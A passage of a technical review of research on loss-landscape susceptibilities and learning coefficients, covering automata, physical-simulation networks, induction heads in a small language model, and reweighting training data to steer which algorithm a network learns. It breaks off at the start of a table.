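Murfet and Troiani hypothesise that a program's internal structure is reflected in the shape of the loss around it, and therefore in the local posterior. Two programs that give the same answers can have differently shaped minima, so the posterior can put more weight on one than the other. The second derivatives of the loss show part of this connection. For table entry i, let g_i(x) be the number of ways a single misreading of that entry makes the answer on x wrong. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the error probabilities of entries i and j is then proportional to the average of g_i(x)g_j(x)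 over inputs x, so it is zero if the two entries never matter for the same input. There is no general definition of a program's internal structure, so Murfet and Troiani support the hypothesis with examples.

*Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar et al., 2026) gives a one-weight example in which the second derivative doesn't determine λ. A machine starts in a reject state and should move to an accept state when it reads the letter A, but with probability w it fails to move. Reading a blank always takes it to the accept state, and it never leaves that state. Suppose the machine runs for three steps and the inputs A, AA and AAA are equally likely. With A or AA, it reads a blank before it stops, so it always ends in the accept state. With AAA, it ends in the wrong state only if it fails to move three times, so e_x = w³ for that input and the loss is w⁶/3. The Hessian at w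 = 0 is zero, and λ is 1/6.

The signs of the loss susceptibilities distinguish the input that exposes the fault, AAA, from the two that repair it, A and AA. At nβ = 100, with a flat prior, the response is about −0.000033 for AAA and 0.000017 for each of A and AA. Extra weight on AAA penalises the fault more heavily, so the posterior narrows and the average loss falls. Extra weight on A or AA has the opposite effect because it takes weight away from AAA.

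### Two subroutines and two separate paths

Most of the study concerns deterministic finite automata, machines that never write and always move right, so each entry in the transition table is just a next state. The task is to accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A, and a string of 0s and 1s if it contains a 0. More than one automaton solves this task. Besides the start, accept and reject states, each automaton has two spare states, s₁ and s₂.

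| Machine and state | Reads A | Reads B | Reads 0 | Reads 1 | Reads blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-routine, start | accept | s₁ | accept | s₂ | unused |
| Two-routine, s₁ | accept | s₁ | unused | unused | reject |
| Two-routine, s₂ | unused | unused | accept | s₂ | reject |
| Waiting, start | s₁ | start | s₁ | start | s₂ |
| Waiting, s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | s₁ | accept |
| Waiting, s₂ | unused | unused | unused | unused | reject |

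The two-routine machine uses s₁ to search for an A and s₂ to search for a 0. If we exchange A with 0, B with 1 and s₁ with s₂ throughout its table, the table stays the same. In their first theorem, Snikkers and colleagues prove that such a symmetry of the program is also a symmetry of its susceptibility matrix. For example, the response of the entry "A in s₁" to the string BA must equal the response of the entry "0 in s₂" to the string 10. With 15 table entries and 28 test strings, the matrix has 420 numbers, which fall into 210 equal pairs. The theorem requires that exchanged strings be equally likely and that the prior and the simulation of the noisy machine are unchanged by the exchange.

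The symmetry was tested on estimated matrices by measuring the share of a matrix's squared size that violates it. For the two-routine machine, this share was 0.016, compared with 0.253 for an exchange of the letters alone, which is not a symmetry of this machine.

The second theorem is about machines like the waiting one. Apart from the start state, its accepted strings pass only through s₁ and the accept state, and its rejected strings only through s₂ and the reject state. Snikkers and colleagues call such a machine path-separable. Let A_C be the observable for a table entry C, the loss when only that entry varies. The covariance formula gives the response to a string x as

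χ = ⟨A_C⟩⟨e_x²⟩ + Cov[A_C, L] − ⟨A_C e_x²⟩.

If x is an accepted string and C is an entry for s₂, the run on x never uses C. Varying C alone cannot cause an error on x, so the last term is zero. The other terms add up to a number that depends only on the entry times a number that depends only on the string, plus another number that depends only on the entry. Each row of this block of the matrix is therefore a linear combination of the same two lists, so the block has rank at most 2. The same holds for rejected strings and the entries for s₁.

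In the estimated matrices, these two blocks had ranks 1 and 2 for the waiting machine. The corresponding blocks for the two-routine machine both had rank 3, because accepted strings such as BA and 10 share its spare states with rejected ones. The waiting machine's first block has rank 1 because its runs use only one table entry in s₂, so the other four rows are zero. A block can therefore have low rank because a routine is very short, rather than because the paths are separate.

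### 38,019 automata with the same answers

The test strings were all 28 non-empty strings of up to three symbols over either alphabet, and each machine ran for five steps. Of the 30.5 billion possible tables, 18,980,499 give the right answers. Many of these differ only in entries that no run uses, so Snikkers and colleagues fixed those entries by a convention, which left 38,019 distinct solutions. They estimated a susceptibility matrix for each solution at nβ = 30.

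They also computed a path-separation score from the runs, without using the susceptibilities. The two spare states can be assigned to an accept side and a reject side in four ways. For each assignment, the score is the average share of intermediate steps that a run spends on the wrong side, and the machine's overall score is the lowest of the four. The overall score is 0 for the waiting machine and 1/16 for the two-routine machine.

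Every machine with a score of zero had an assignment for which both blocks had rank at most 2, and no other machine had one. The first part of this result was guaranteed, because Snikkers and colleagues prove that the estimated blocks of a path-separable machine satisfy the bound, apart from rounding errors, for any number of samples and however badly the sampler explores the posterior. The empirical finding is that no machine with mixed paths had low rank by accident. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the higher ranks of these machines, since the third singular value in the blocks that exceeded the bound was typically about half the largest one.

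The match between having mixed paths and exceeding the rank bound has exceptions when only one assignment of the states is tested. With both spare states on the accept side, two of the 8,666 machines with mixed paths still satisfy the bound. With s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, the block for accepted strings exceeds the bound in 99.8 per cent of the mixed machines, but the block for rejected strings has rank 2 in most machines with mixed paths and most without. The match is perfect only when all four assignments are combined.

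The matrices also form clusters. In a two-dimensional map that puts similar matrices close together, the path-separable machines form a large group of their own. Such maps can create spurious groups, so Snikkers and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the matrices. It identified the path-separable machines in a held-out set without error. The clusters are less clear at low nβ, where machines with small positive scores are mixed in with the path-separable ones. The two groups separate gradually as nβ increases to about 17.

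The clusters are clear in one sampler's output, but it is unconfirmed whether exact posterior averages would give the same ones. Snikkers and colleagues compared this sampler with a slower one on one automaton, using a similarity score between 0 and 1. With a flat base prior, the two agreed to at least 0.988. With the prior used in the main study, which concentrates near ordinary machines, agreement fell to 0.49, no better than the similarity between path-separable and mixed machines among their examples (0.4 to 0.6). They regard the check as uninformative for this prior because the slower sampler works poorly with it.

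The large study also used a simulator whose result depends on the order of the table's entries, which breaks one condition of the symmetry theorem. The predicted symmetries still appeared approximately. With a second simulator that meets the condition, the median symmetry violation was 0.015 for machines that treat the two alphabets alike and 0.183 for the others.

### What the paths imply for longer strings

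Snikkers and colleagues did not test strings outside the set of 28, where the solutions can disagree. For example, an automaton can solve all 28 strings but wrongly reject BBBA, which the two-routine and waiting machines both accept within five steps. This automaton accepts whenever it reads an A. It moves to s₁ on the first B, to s₂ on the second and to the reject state on the third. It also rejects on a blank in s₁ and s₂, and treats 0s and 1s in the same way.

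Every path-separable machine in the set classifies all longer strings over either alphabet correctly, if it may take two steps more than the string's length. Such a machine rejects B and accepts BA, and the two runs share their first step. Accepting and rejecting runs may share only the start state, so the machine must stay there as long as it reads only Bs. After the first A, it can use only table entries that the short strings already test, and these entries lead to acceptance. The same reasoning applies to 0s and 1s.

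The rank test identifies at least 29,353 of the 38,019 solutions as path-separable. So in this task, a structure detectable from susceptibilities guarantees generalisation. Low rank alone would not justify this conclusion, which depends on knowing what the structure means for this task. The test misses some solutions that generalise, such as the two-routine machine, which also handles longer strings. An experimenter could find the structure more directly by changing one table entry at a time and recording which answers change.

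### Percolation: varying a physical parameter

When training data come from a physical simulation, researchers know the laws behind the data and can vary them, even though the trained network has no table of rules to compare with its susceptibilities. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) did this with two systems in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*.

The first was percolation, a standard model of how fluid gets through a porous material. Each site of a 16×16 grid is full with probability h and otherwise empty, so h is a physical parameter rather than a mixing weight. The researchers kept only grids in which a connected path of full sites runs from the bottom to the top. A transformer with 15 million weights learned to predict the sites one by one, row by row from the bottom. It received h as an input, and the training grids had values of h spread evenly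 between 0.35 and 0.6.

Raising h slightly gives more weight to grids with more full sites. If K is the number of full sites in a grid, the loss of the weights w changes at the rate

dL^h(w)/dh = Cov[K, ℓ(w)] / (h(1 − h)),

where the covariance is over grids and ℓ(w) is the loss on one grid. By the covariance formula, χ(h) is minus the covariance of this rate with the observable, here the loss L^h itself, under the posterior for that h. A positive χ(h) means that a slight increase in h moves the posterior towards weights with a higher loss on the original grids.

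The response was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank towards zero at every h as training continued. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this to mean that the network first fit the middle of the range best and then became calibrated across the whole range. They attribute the pattern to the mixture of training values, not to percolation. Weights trained on the mixture may not minimise the loss for any particular h, so the response also depends on how far the weights are from such a minimum.

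To isolate percolation, they used the loss only at critical sites, which must be full for the grid to percolate, given the sites the network has already seen. This part of the response was positive over the whole range and larger at lower h. They concluded that a network would learn percolation more easily if trained at lower h.

The researchers tested the prediction by training new networks on data weighted towards low or high h. They gave every network the bottom halves of grids drawn from the same even mixture of h values, had it complete the top halves, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. As predicted, networks trained mainly on low h learned to produce percolating grids faster, and those trained mainly on high h learned more slowly.

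A simple calculation supports the same conclusion, though. A network that ignores percolation gives a critical site a probability of about h of being full, so its loss there is about −log h, which is 1.05 at h = 0.35 and 0.51 at h = 0.6. Ignoring percolation therefore increases the loss more when h is low, which may be why networks learn percolation faster there.

The study doesn't test whether susceptibilities locate a change in the data better than the loss does, but it does visually compare several measures as guides to choosing training data. The ordinary loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, so it was not a clear guide. The size of the loss gradient was noisy. The dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the loss at critical sites ranked the values of h consistently, but it changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. The comparison favours the susceptibility,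 which used only the critical sites, whereas the ordinary loss covers every site. A fairer comparison would use the loss at critical sites for each h. The calculation above suggests that this loss would also have favoured low h, at least early in training.

The physical system has a known transition at h ≈ 0.593, just inside the training range, where percolation becomes possible on an infinite grid. Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing special in the susceptibility there. They had not designed the experiment to look for the transition, and they suspect that a 16×16 grid is too small to show it.

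### Colliding particles: introducing a parameter

The second system was a simulation of 64 identical round particles falling and colliding in a two-dimensional box. A transformer with about 433,000 weights predicted the particles' positions and velocities a short time later. The network cannot learn to resolve collisions without its attention heads, because only the heads pass information between particles.

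This system has no parameter like h, so Hitchcock and colleagues introduced one. They chose a measurable quantity ψ(x), the total collision force in state x, then multiplied the probability of each state by e^(hψ(x)) and rescaled the results to sum to one. At h = 0 the training distribution is unchanged, and a small positive h favours states with a high total collision force. The force between two particles is proportional to their overlap, and an overlap of one hundredth of a diameter produces a force about equal to the weight of one particle. They measured the susceptibility only at h = 0, so the experiment doesn't show how it varies with h.

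The susceptibility of the loss with only the attention heads free to vary was positive early in training, meaning that extra collisions in the data would have raised the average loss of the sampled networks. It then quickly turned negative as the prediction error for colliding particles fell sharply. The susceptibility with all weights free stayed roughly flat during this change.

The timing supports the view that the heads' response reflects a real ability to resolve collisions. But the prediction error for colliding particles shows the same event directly, without posterior sampling. The heads' role was also clear from the architecture, so the experiment checks the method on a known case, and it depended on choosing the right component. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically study how the results depend on the sampler's settings, either in this system or in percolation.

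Neither physical experiment measures out-of-distribution accuracy. The percolation tests used the same range of h as the training data, and the collision error shows when an ability appears but not whether it extends to new conditions, such as a more crowded box. However, the retraining result shows that a susceptibility can correctly predict which change in the data will speed up learning.

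## Repeated text and the copying circuit of a small language model

It is harder to find out what each attention head does in a language model than in the particle simulation, where the architecture alone determined what the heads had to do. The training text contains many kinds of pattern, and different heads may deal with different ones. Since 2024, researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators have examined the same small language model in a series of studies. They first measured the LLC of the whole network during training, then that of single heads. Later they used susceptibilities to group the heads, and finally they changed the training data to strengthen or suppress one group.

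The model is a transformer with about 3 million weights. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile to predict the next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a symbol. The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so "wavelength" takes three: "wa", "vel" and "ength". The model has two layers of eight attention heads each, without the MLP layers that most transformers have. The papers label heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

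### How the induction circuit copies

The network holds a vector at each position in a text, which initially describes the token there. An attention head compares this vector with those at earlier positions, gives each position a weight, and adds information from the heavily weighted positions to the current vector. Heads in the second layer can use the information that first-layer heads have added.

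The induction circuit, which Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, relies on repetition in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dorn" and "Mr" appears again some lines later. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to the vector at "Dorn" the information that the token before it was "Mr". In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Mr" gives most of its attention weight to positions whose previous token was "Mr". It therefore copies information from "Dorn", which raises the predicted probability of "Dorn" as the next token.

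This rule also works for names that never occurred in the training data, so it is a simple case of generalisation. Olsson and colleagues test it on repeated random tokens using a prefix-matching score, which measures how much weight a head gives to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

In this model, the previous-token heads are 0:1 and 0:4, and the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. Head 0:5, which mainly gives weight to the current token, also belongs to the circuit.

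### Stages in the LLC curve

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout training. They smoothed the curve and used its plateaus to divide training into five stages. They then looked for changes in the network's predictions and attention patterns during each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
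|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | predictions approach the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | network uses token positions and predicts common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads develop |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads develop, and predictions improve more with longer context |
| LM5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | no significant change found |

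Other training runs gave similar stages. The match between stages and changes is informative because the boundaries came from the LLC, without using any information about circuits, but it is only approximate. The heads of the future circuit begin to work together in LM2, and the circuit then takes two stages to form. The study tracked several measures of behaviour and structure, but it does not estimate how well arbitrary boundaries would have matched them.

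The LLC fell during LM3, just as the circuit began to form. If the loss does not rise, weights with a lower LLC have lower free energy at every n, ignoring the formula's smaller terms. The delay before the fall must then come from the path gradient descent takes, as in grokking. Hoogland and colleagues regard explaining such falls theoretically as an open problem. They also leave to future work whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, so the word "drives" in their title is stronger than their evidence supports.

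### The LLC of a single head

A single LLC for the whole network can't show which heads are changing. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) therefore refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC applies the volume law to the weights of one head, with all other weights frozen. The data-refined LLC replaces the training loss with the loss on another dataset, such as computer code.

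The weight-refined curves of the heads were similar at first and then diverged. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the types of head: previous-token, current-token, induction and multigram. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with gaps, and multigram heads are those whose removal mainly harms the prediction of such sequences. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more multigrams tended to have a higher LLC, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as copying or closing brackets, had a lower one. This is consistent with the LLC measuring complexity.

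The induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 had almost the same LLC on the training text, but 1:6 had a much higher LLC on code. The researchers predicted that 1:6 specialises in repeated patterns that are common in code. They tested this by removing each head and finding the tokens whose loss rose most. For 1:6, these tokens involved punctuation and special characters more often than for 1:7.

That experiment changed the data only for the measurement, after training ended. It provides evidence about what head 1:6 does, but doesn't show that code in the training data caused that behaviour. Wang and colleagues say only that code may have influenced the head. A direct test would be to train new networks on text with less code.

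They also measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which contains only the patterns one layer can learn. Early in training, the heads' LLC estimates on this text were close to those on the full data, but around LM3 they began to fall below them. During LM3, the estimates on the generated text declined for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for the heads in the second. The researchers suggest that the two layers were beginning to work together on more complex multigrams, and support this with other methods.

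The sampler settings limit how these estimates can be interpreted. Baker and colleagues reused this study's settings, which they list as nβ = 30 and a localisation strength of γ = 300. With these values, a quadratic direction of curvature 1 contributes about 0.05 to the LLC estimate instead of 0.5, because the pull towards the trained weights is ten times as strong as the pull from the loss. As with the ResNet18 estimates, the differences between heads may therefore partly reflect curvature. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the values are accurate, but have reason to believe that the order of the heads is correct.

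### Grouping the heads by their susceptibilities

A refined LLC requires the researcher to choose a dataset in advance. Baker and colleagues instead computed per-token susceptibilities for all 16 heads and looked for patterns in the resulting matrix. They drew 20,000 tokens at random from each of their datasets, which included legal opinions, patents, code and corporate emails.

If susceptibilities are additive, the response to a mixture with 10 per cent probe data should be a tenth of the average per-token susceptibility over the probe data. A line fitted across heads and datasets had a slope of 9.8, against a predicted 10, and a correlation of 0.96. The per-token values can therefore explain the differences between heads on a whole dataset. For example, head 0:1 had an unusually negative susceptibility to code. About a third of the gap between its total negative response and that of head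 0:0 came from a single token, the space, which made up roughly a quarter of the sample.

A token's susceptibility also depends on its context. For head 0:0, the token "to" usually had a positive susceptibility as an English word and a negative one inside a mathematical formatting command. On the interpretation introduced earlier, the head suppresses "to" as an English word and expresses it inside the command.

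Baker and colleagues then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately, after standardising the values for each head.

| Share of variance | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First component | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second component | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third component | 0.73% | 0.11% |

The first component is nearly uniform across the heads, so all the heads in a layer respond to a token in almost the same way. Its share of the variance corresponds to an average correlation between heads of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. Word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets have positive values on this component, while word starts and spaces have negative ones. Baker and colleagues interpret this pattern as evidence that the network has learned to divide text into words.

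The second component separates the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. The five heads named above, and no others, have positive loadings. In the data, the component contrasts word endings with induction patterns. An induction pattern is a pair of tokens that repeats a pair from earlier in the text, where the second token generally follows the first no more than 5 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction patterns and the other heads suppress them, and that the reverse is true for word endings. The third component is partly related to closing brackets, but less clearly.

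### How much weight the second component can bear

The standard deviation of tokens along the first component is 16 times that along the second in layer 1, and about 7 times in layer 0. The second component's small share of the variance is a poor guide to whether it is noise.

One reason is that the estimator itself can produce a large first component. Its baseline lets all the weights vary, unlike its other terms, so for head C and token z one can rearrange it as

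−Cov_C[A_C, ℓ_z − L] + ⟨A_C⟩(D_all(z) − D_C(z)).

Here A_C is the excess loss when only the head varies, and D(z) is the average of ℓ_z − L with either all the weights or only the head's weights varying. If varying one head changes the token's loss much less than varying the whole network, D_C(z) is almost the same for every head. The second term is then a shared list of token values multiplied by a different constant for each head. Standardising removes the constant and leaves a uniform component.

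Tokens have a high value on that list if their loss rises more than average when the whole network varies. Tokens that the network normally predicts well, such as word endings, repeated phrases and closing brackets, should behave this way, and these are the tokens with positive values on the first component. The component may therefore reflect which predictions are fragile more than what the heads do. Reporting the two terms separately would show how much of the component comes from the baseline.

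The shared term would also explain a puzzling result in *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026), where every head has a positive susceptibility to induction patterns before standardisation. Taken literally, the sign rule would mean that even the induction heads suppress copying. But the second component describes how heads differ from the common response, so "expression" is relative to that response.

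Baker and colleagues redrew the tokens ten times to test the component's stability, and the loadings hardly changed. But this tests only whether the component depends on the choice of tokens. Each head's susceptibilities for all the tokens come from the same few hundred sampled networks, so an error in that sample affects many tokens consistently and reappears when the tokens are redrawn.

The other training runs are better evidence. Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more networks with different random seeds, which have induction heads in other positions, such as 1:0 in one network and 1:1 and 1:3 in another. In each network, the heads with positive loadings were again those in the induction circuit. Eight heads can be split into two groups in 127 ways, so noise would be unlikely to produce the right split even once. A separate analysis, which used whole datasets at many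 checkpoints instead of single tokens, also distinguished the multigram heads from the induction heads, and its second component accounted for 10.76 per cent of the variance.

The second component is therefore good evidence that the circuit's heads respond distinctively to data. It is weaker evidence about what any one token does, because both word endings and induction patterns contribute to it. In the head and dataset pairs that Baker and colleagues show, per-token susceptibilities had almost no correlation with the change in loss after removing the head. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. It also means that removing the head, a standard test of its function, doesn't confirm the individual susceptibility values.

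### A map of tokens during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) tracks the same susceptibilities over training. Each token has 16 values, one per head, and the paper uses the UMAP algorithm to place tokens with similar values close together on a map.

At step 900, one component explained 98.81 per cent of the variance, and the map was a thin strip in which tokens were barely grouped by kind. By the end of training, this share had fallen to 95.19 per cent, and word endings, numbers, brackets and induction patterns occupied different bands. The strip thickened as induction patterns separated from the other tokens, at about the time the circuit formed. Maps of the other three networks had a similar layout.

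The researchers also found a group on the map that they had not been looking for. Spaces and line breaks that follow a long run of other spacing tokens formed a fin on the side of the strip, from which they infer that the network counts spacing tokens. Spaces matter partly because this tokeniser often treats them as separate tokens.

Wang and Murfet tested whether the training data produced this structure. When they trained a network on text with the long runs of spaces removed, the fin lost its orderly shape. When they trained a network on the original text with added runs of up to 50 closing curly brackets, a new fin of brackets appeared. The first experiment is a fair test because they measured the network on the original text. In the second, however, they measured the network on the modified text, which contains many long runs of brackets that the original lacks. Mapping the original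 network's responses to the modified text would show whether the new fin depends on training with the added brackets.

### Patterning: from a desired change to a change in the data

For the fins, Wang and Murfet guessed which data to change by looking at the map. Patterning calculates the change instead. Let dh be a list of small changes in the weights of the training examples, and dμ the resulting changes in the posterior averages of the observables. To first order, and apart from the factor nβ, the susceptibility matrix χ relates them:

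dμ = χ dh.

The singular value decomposition splits χ into separate modes:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of weights over the examples, each u is a pattern over the observables, and σ is the strength of the connection between them. Reweighting the data by one unit of v₂ changes the averages by σ₂ units of u₂ and has no effect on the other modes. To reach a chosen target, the pseudo-inverse χ† divides the target's component in each mode by that mode's strength:

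dh = χ† dμ = (u₁·dμ/σ₁)v₁ + (u₂·dμ/σ₂)v₂ + …

If several reweightings reach the target, this one has the smallest sum of squares. If none does, this one comes as close as possible.

For example, suppose the first of two heads has susceptibilities of 5.5 and 4.5 to two examples, and the second has susceptibilities of 4.5 and 5.5. The uniform mode has strength 10, and the mode that distinguishes the heads has strength 1. Raising both heads' averages by 1 requires adding 0.1 to the weight of each example. Raising the first head's average by 1 and lowering the second's by 1 requires changing the weights by +1 and −1, ten times as much.

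Weak modes are also sensitive to errors in the estimated susceptibilities. If the true values were 5.25 and 4.75, each estimate would be off by about 5 per cent, but the same reweighting would produce half the intended difference between the heads. The induction circuit belongs to a weak mode, so patterning needs more accurate estimates to predict the size of the circuit's response than to find its direction.

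### Weighting the circuit's tokens 0, 1, 2 or 4 times

Wang and Murfet targeted the second mode to strengthen or weaken the induction circuit. With this target, the formula reduces to reweighting the data along v₂. They scored tokens on the second component using the susceptibilities of the original network after training, then used the scores to guide the training of new networks from scratch.

Tokens with a score below −2, which tend to be induction patterns, had their loss multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the setting. Tokens with a score above 0 kept a weight of 1. Between −2 and 0, the weight changed linearly with the score, so a token at −1 had a weight of 2.5 when the multiplier was 4. A token with weight 0 stayed in the text as context, but the network was not trained to predict it.

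Wang and Murfet trained four networks for each setting. They computed susceptibilities for only about 4,000 steps' worth of data, so they trained the networks on that data repeatedly, for up to about 20,000 steps.

| Weight | Prefix matching | Number of induction heads | Variance of second component (one network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost no induction heads form | close to none | 0.98% |
| 1 | normal | usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
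| 2 | rises earlier and ends higher | not stated | 2.88% |
| 4 | rises earlier and ends higher | often three | 2.16% |

The previous-token heads' scores followed a similar pattern. With weight 0, the susceptibilities to induction patterns were about a tenth of their normal size. The networks with weights 2 and 4 reached roughly normal values sooner than usual.

The variance of the second component drops when the circuit is missing, but it doesn't rise with the circuit's strength. Among the three settings where the circuit is present, the variance was lowest at weight 4, which had the most induction heads. In the original network, trained on unweighted data, it was 2.24 per cent, so differences of this size can arise without any change in the token weights.

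Stronger copying did not make the networks better at predicting ordinary text. On the original distribution, the network with normal weights had the lowest loss and the one with weight 0 had the highest. This is expected, because only the normal weights match the test distribution. As a side effect, setting the weight to 0 somewhat changed the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

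### What the susceptibilities contributed

Most of this result would follow from any account of gradient training, without a posterior, degeneracy or a matrix inverse, although Wang and Murfet regard it as confirmation of patterning's prediction. A network develops a copying circuit because copying lowers its loss on repeated phrases. Removing those phrases from the loss largely removes the benefit of copying, while counting them four times increases it, so the circuit should form sooner.

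The experiment also tests only the direction of the change the formula predicts. The exact solution for strengthening the circuit would reduce the weight of tokens with positive scores, but the experiment did not change their weights. The formula applies to small changes around a trained network, whereas the experiment made large changes, setting token weights to 0 and 4, and trained new networks from random initialisation. The formula predicts changes in each head's average excess loss, but Wang and Murfet report attention scores, susceptibilities and test loss. Comparing predicted and measured excess losses for small reweightings would test the formula directly.

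The susceptibilities contributed the choice of which tokens to remove. The scores came from the network's responses, not from a rule about repetition, and they were accurate enough that removing the selected tokens almost eliminated the circuit. This independently supports the interpretation of the second component. Selecting tokens this way could be valuable in a larger model, where nobody has a definition of the relevant pattern.

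This circuit, however, already has a definition, and the experiment compares only with unweighted training. Assigning the same weights to random tokens would rule out effects of changing the overall size of the loss, but a random choice is easy to beat. A harder comparison would apply the same weights to induction patterns found by a simple rule, such as looking for a rare pair of tokens that occurs again, with the total weight matched. Using susceptibilities to weight tokens would improve on this rule if it changed the circuit more for the same total weight, or changed it equally with fewer side effects.

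The most informative tokens are those on which the susceptibility scores and the repeated-pair rule disagree. Some tokens may have strongly negative scores without completing a repeated pair, and some that do complete one may have scores near zero or above. Researchers could remove each group from the loss in separate training runs. If removing the first group affected the circuit and removing the second did not, the susceptibilities would contain information about training that the rule misses. The difference would need to be substantial to justify the extra computation here, since computing the scores took about 500 times as much as training the network, and finding repeated pairs takes one pass through the text.

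## Choosing between two algorithms for bracket sequences

Unlike the experiment in which reweighting tokens changed how well a small language model copied repeated text, Wang and Murfet's second experiment tested networks on a kind of input missing from their training data. Two rules fit the training data perfectly and disagree only on strings that the data leave out. Wang and Murfet varied the data, estimated how the LLC of each solution changed, and recorded which rule newly trained networks applied to the missing strings. This is the most direct test of whether training data shapes generalisation through the geometry of the loss landscape.

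### Two rules that agree on every training string

The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025). A network reads a string of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and answers true or false. Under the equal-count rule, the answer is true if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones. The rules therefore disagree only on strings with equal counts in the wrong order, such as `))((`.

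One can draw a bracket string as a path that goes up one step at each opening bracket and down one step at each closing bracket. The path ends at height zero if the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and it also never goes below zero if the brackets are correctly nested.

| String | Final height | Positions below zero | Equal-count answer | Nesting answer | In the training data |
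|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 0 | 0 | true | true | yes |
| `(())))` | −2 | 2 | false | false | yes |
| `)())()` | −2 | 5 | false | false | yes |
| `))((` | 0 | 3 | true | false | no |

The training set contains 200,000 different strings, and each network sees all of them five times. Half satisfy both the counting and nesting rules, and half satisfy neither. The out-of-distribution test consists of 1,000 strings that satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule, and only the answer "false" is scored as correct. A network that follows the nesting rule therefore scores 1, and one that only counts brackets scores 0.

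### What influences the choice of rule

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and varied the number of heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings from the training distribution.

No one-layer network learned nesting. Most counted, but 18 classified the excluded strings by their first symbol alone, which gives an out-of-distribution accuracy of about 0.55. Two-layer networks tended towards nesting, and three-layer networks varied most. Weight decay moved two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture. Full nesting was rare. 28 networks scored at least 0.9, and only three rejected every excluded string.

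Changing only the starting weights or only the data order could shift the score by more than 0.9. Networks that settled on nesting often did so long after they had fitted the training distribution, much as in grokking.

### A matrix with two rows

Wang and Murfet use two observables, the excess loss near a nesting solution and the excess loss near an equal-count solution. Their averages track the two solutions' LLCs, and when the losses are equal, the posterior puts more weight on the solution with the lower LLC. Steering training towards nesting therefore means lowering the first average and raising the second, a target written as (−1, +1).

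The susceptibility matrix has one row for each solution, χ^N and χ^EQ, and one column for each training string. Let a be the sum of the squared entries of χ^N, c the same sum for χ^EQ, and b the sum of the products of matching entries. If neither row is a multiple of the other, the pseudo-inverse is χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹. The entries of the 2×2 matrix χχᵀ are a, b, b and c, and applying its inverse to the target gives the two numbers −(b + c) and a + b, both divided by ac − b². These are the coefficients of the two rows in the solution:

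dh = [(a + b)χ^EQ − (b + c)χ^N] / (ac − b²).

Suppose there are only two strings, with χ^N = (2, 0) and χ^EQ = (0, 1). Then a = 4, b = 0 and c = 1, so dh = (−0.5, 1). Reducing the first string's weight by 0.5 changes the nesting average by 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and increasing the second string's weight by 1 changes the equal-count average by 1 × 1 = +1.

The susceptibility gap, χ^EQ − χ^N, is a simpler guide. In this example the gap is (−2, 1). Its signs are right, but it changes the averages by −4 and +1 instead of −1 and +1. Wang and Murfet derive the gap from the full formula by assuming that b = 0 and a = c. Assuming a = c is enough, because the two coefficients are then equal for any b, and dh is the gap divided by a − b. For example, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the gap is (−1, 1) and changes the averages by exactly −1 and +1.

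When a and c differ, the gap can produce changes far from the target. It changes the nesting average by b − a and the equal-count average by c − b, so both fall if c < b < a. With rows (3, 1) and (1, 0), the changes are −7 and −2.

### From susceptibilities to new strings

Wang and Murfet estimated susceptibilities for 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained, using 1,024 strings from the training distribution. They averaged the values over the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91 each) and over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0). They then looked at the strings where the two averages differed most.

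The strings at one extreme were "almost nested", meaning correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like `(())))`. Their susceptibility was much higher in the nesting networks, so extra weight on them should raise the LLC of nesting. The strings at the other extreme were "almost equal", like `)())()`, with bracket counts that differ by two and paths that run mostly below zero. Some true strings were equally extreme in this direction, but Wang and Murfet found no clear pattern in them and left them out.

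They wrote a recipe for each kind of false string and generated thousands of new examples, rather than using the computed weights for training. Elliott and Murfet describe the pseudo-inverse as supplying only the direction of the change, with its size chosen separately. Here even the direction depended on a human description of a few strings. About 5 in 1,000 randomly generated strings fit the almost-nested recipe, so only two or three of the roughly 512 false strings in the sample would be expected to fit it exactly.

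| Training set | False strings removed | Strings added | Share of that kind among false strings |
|---|---|---|---|
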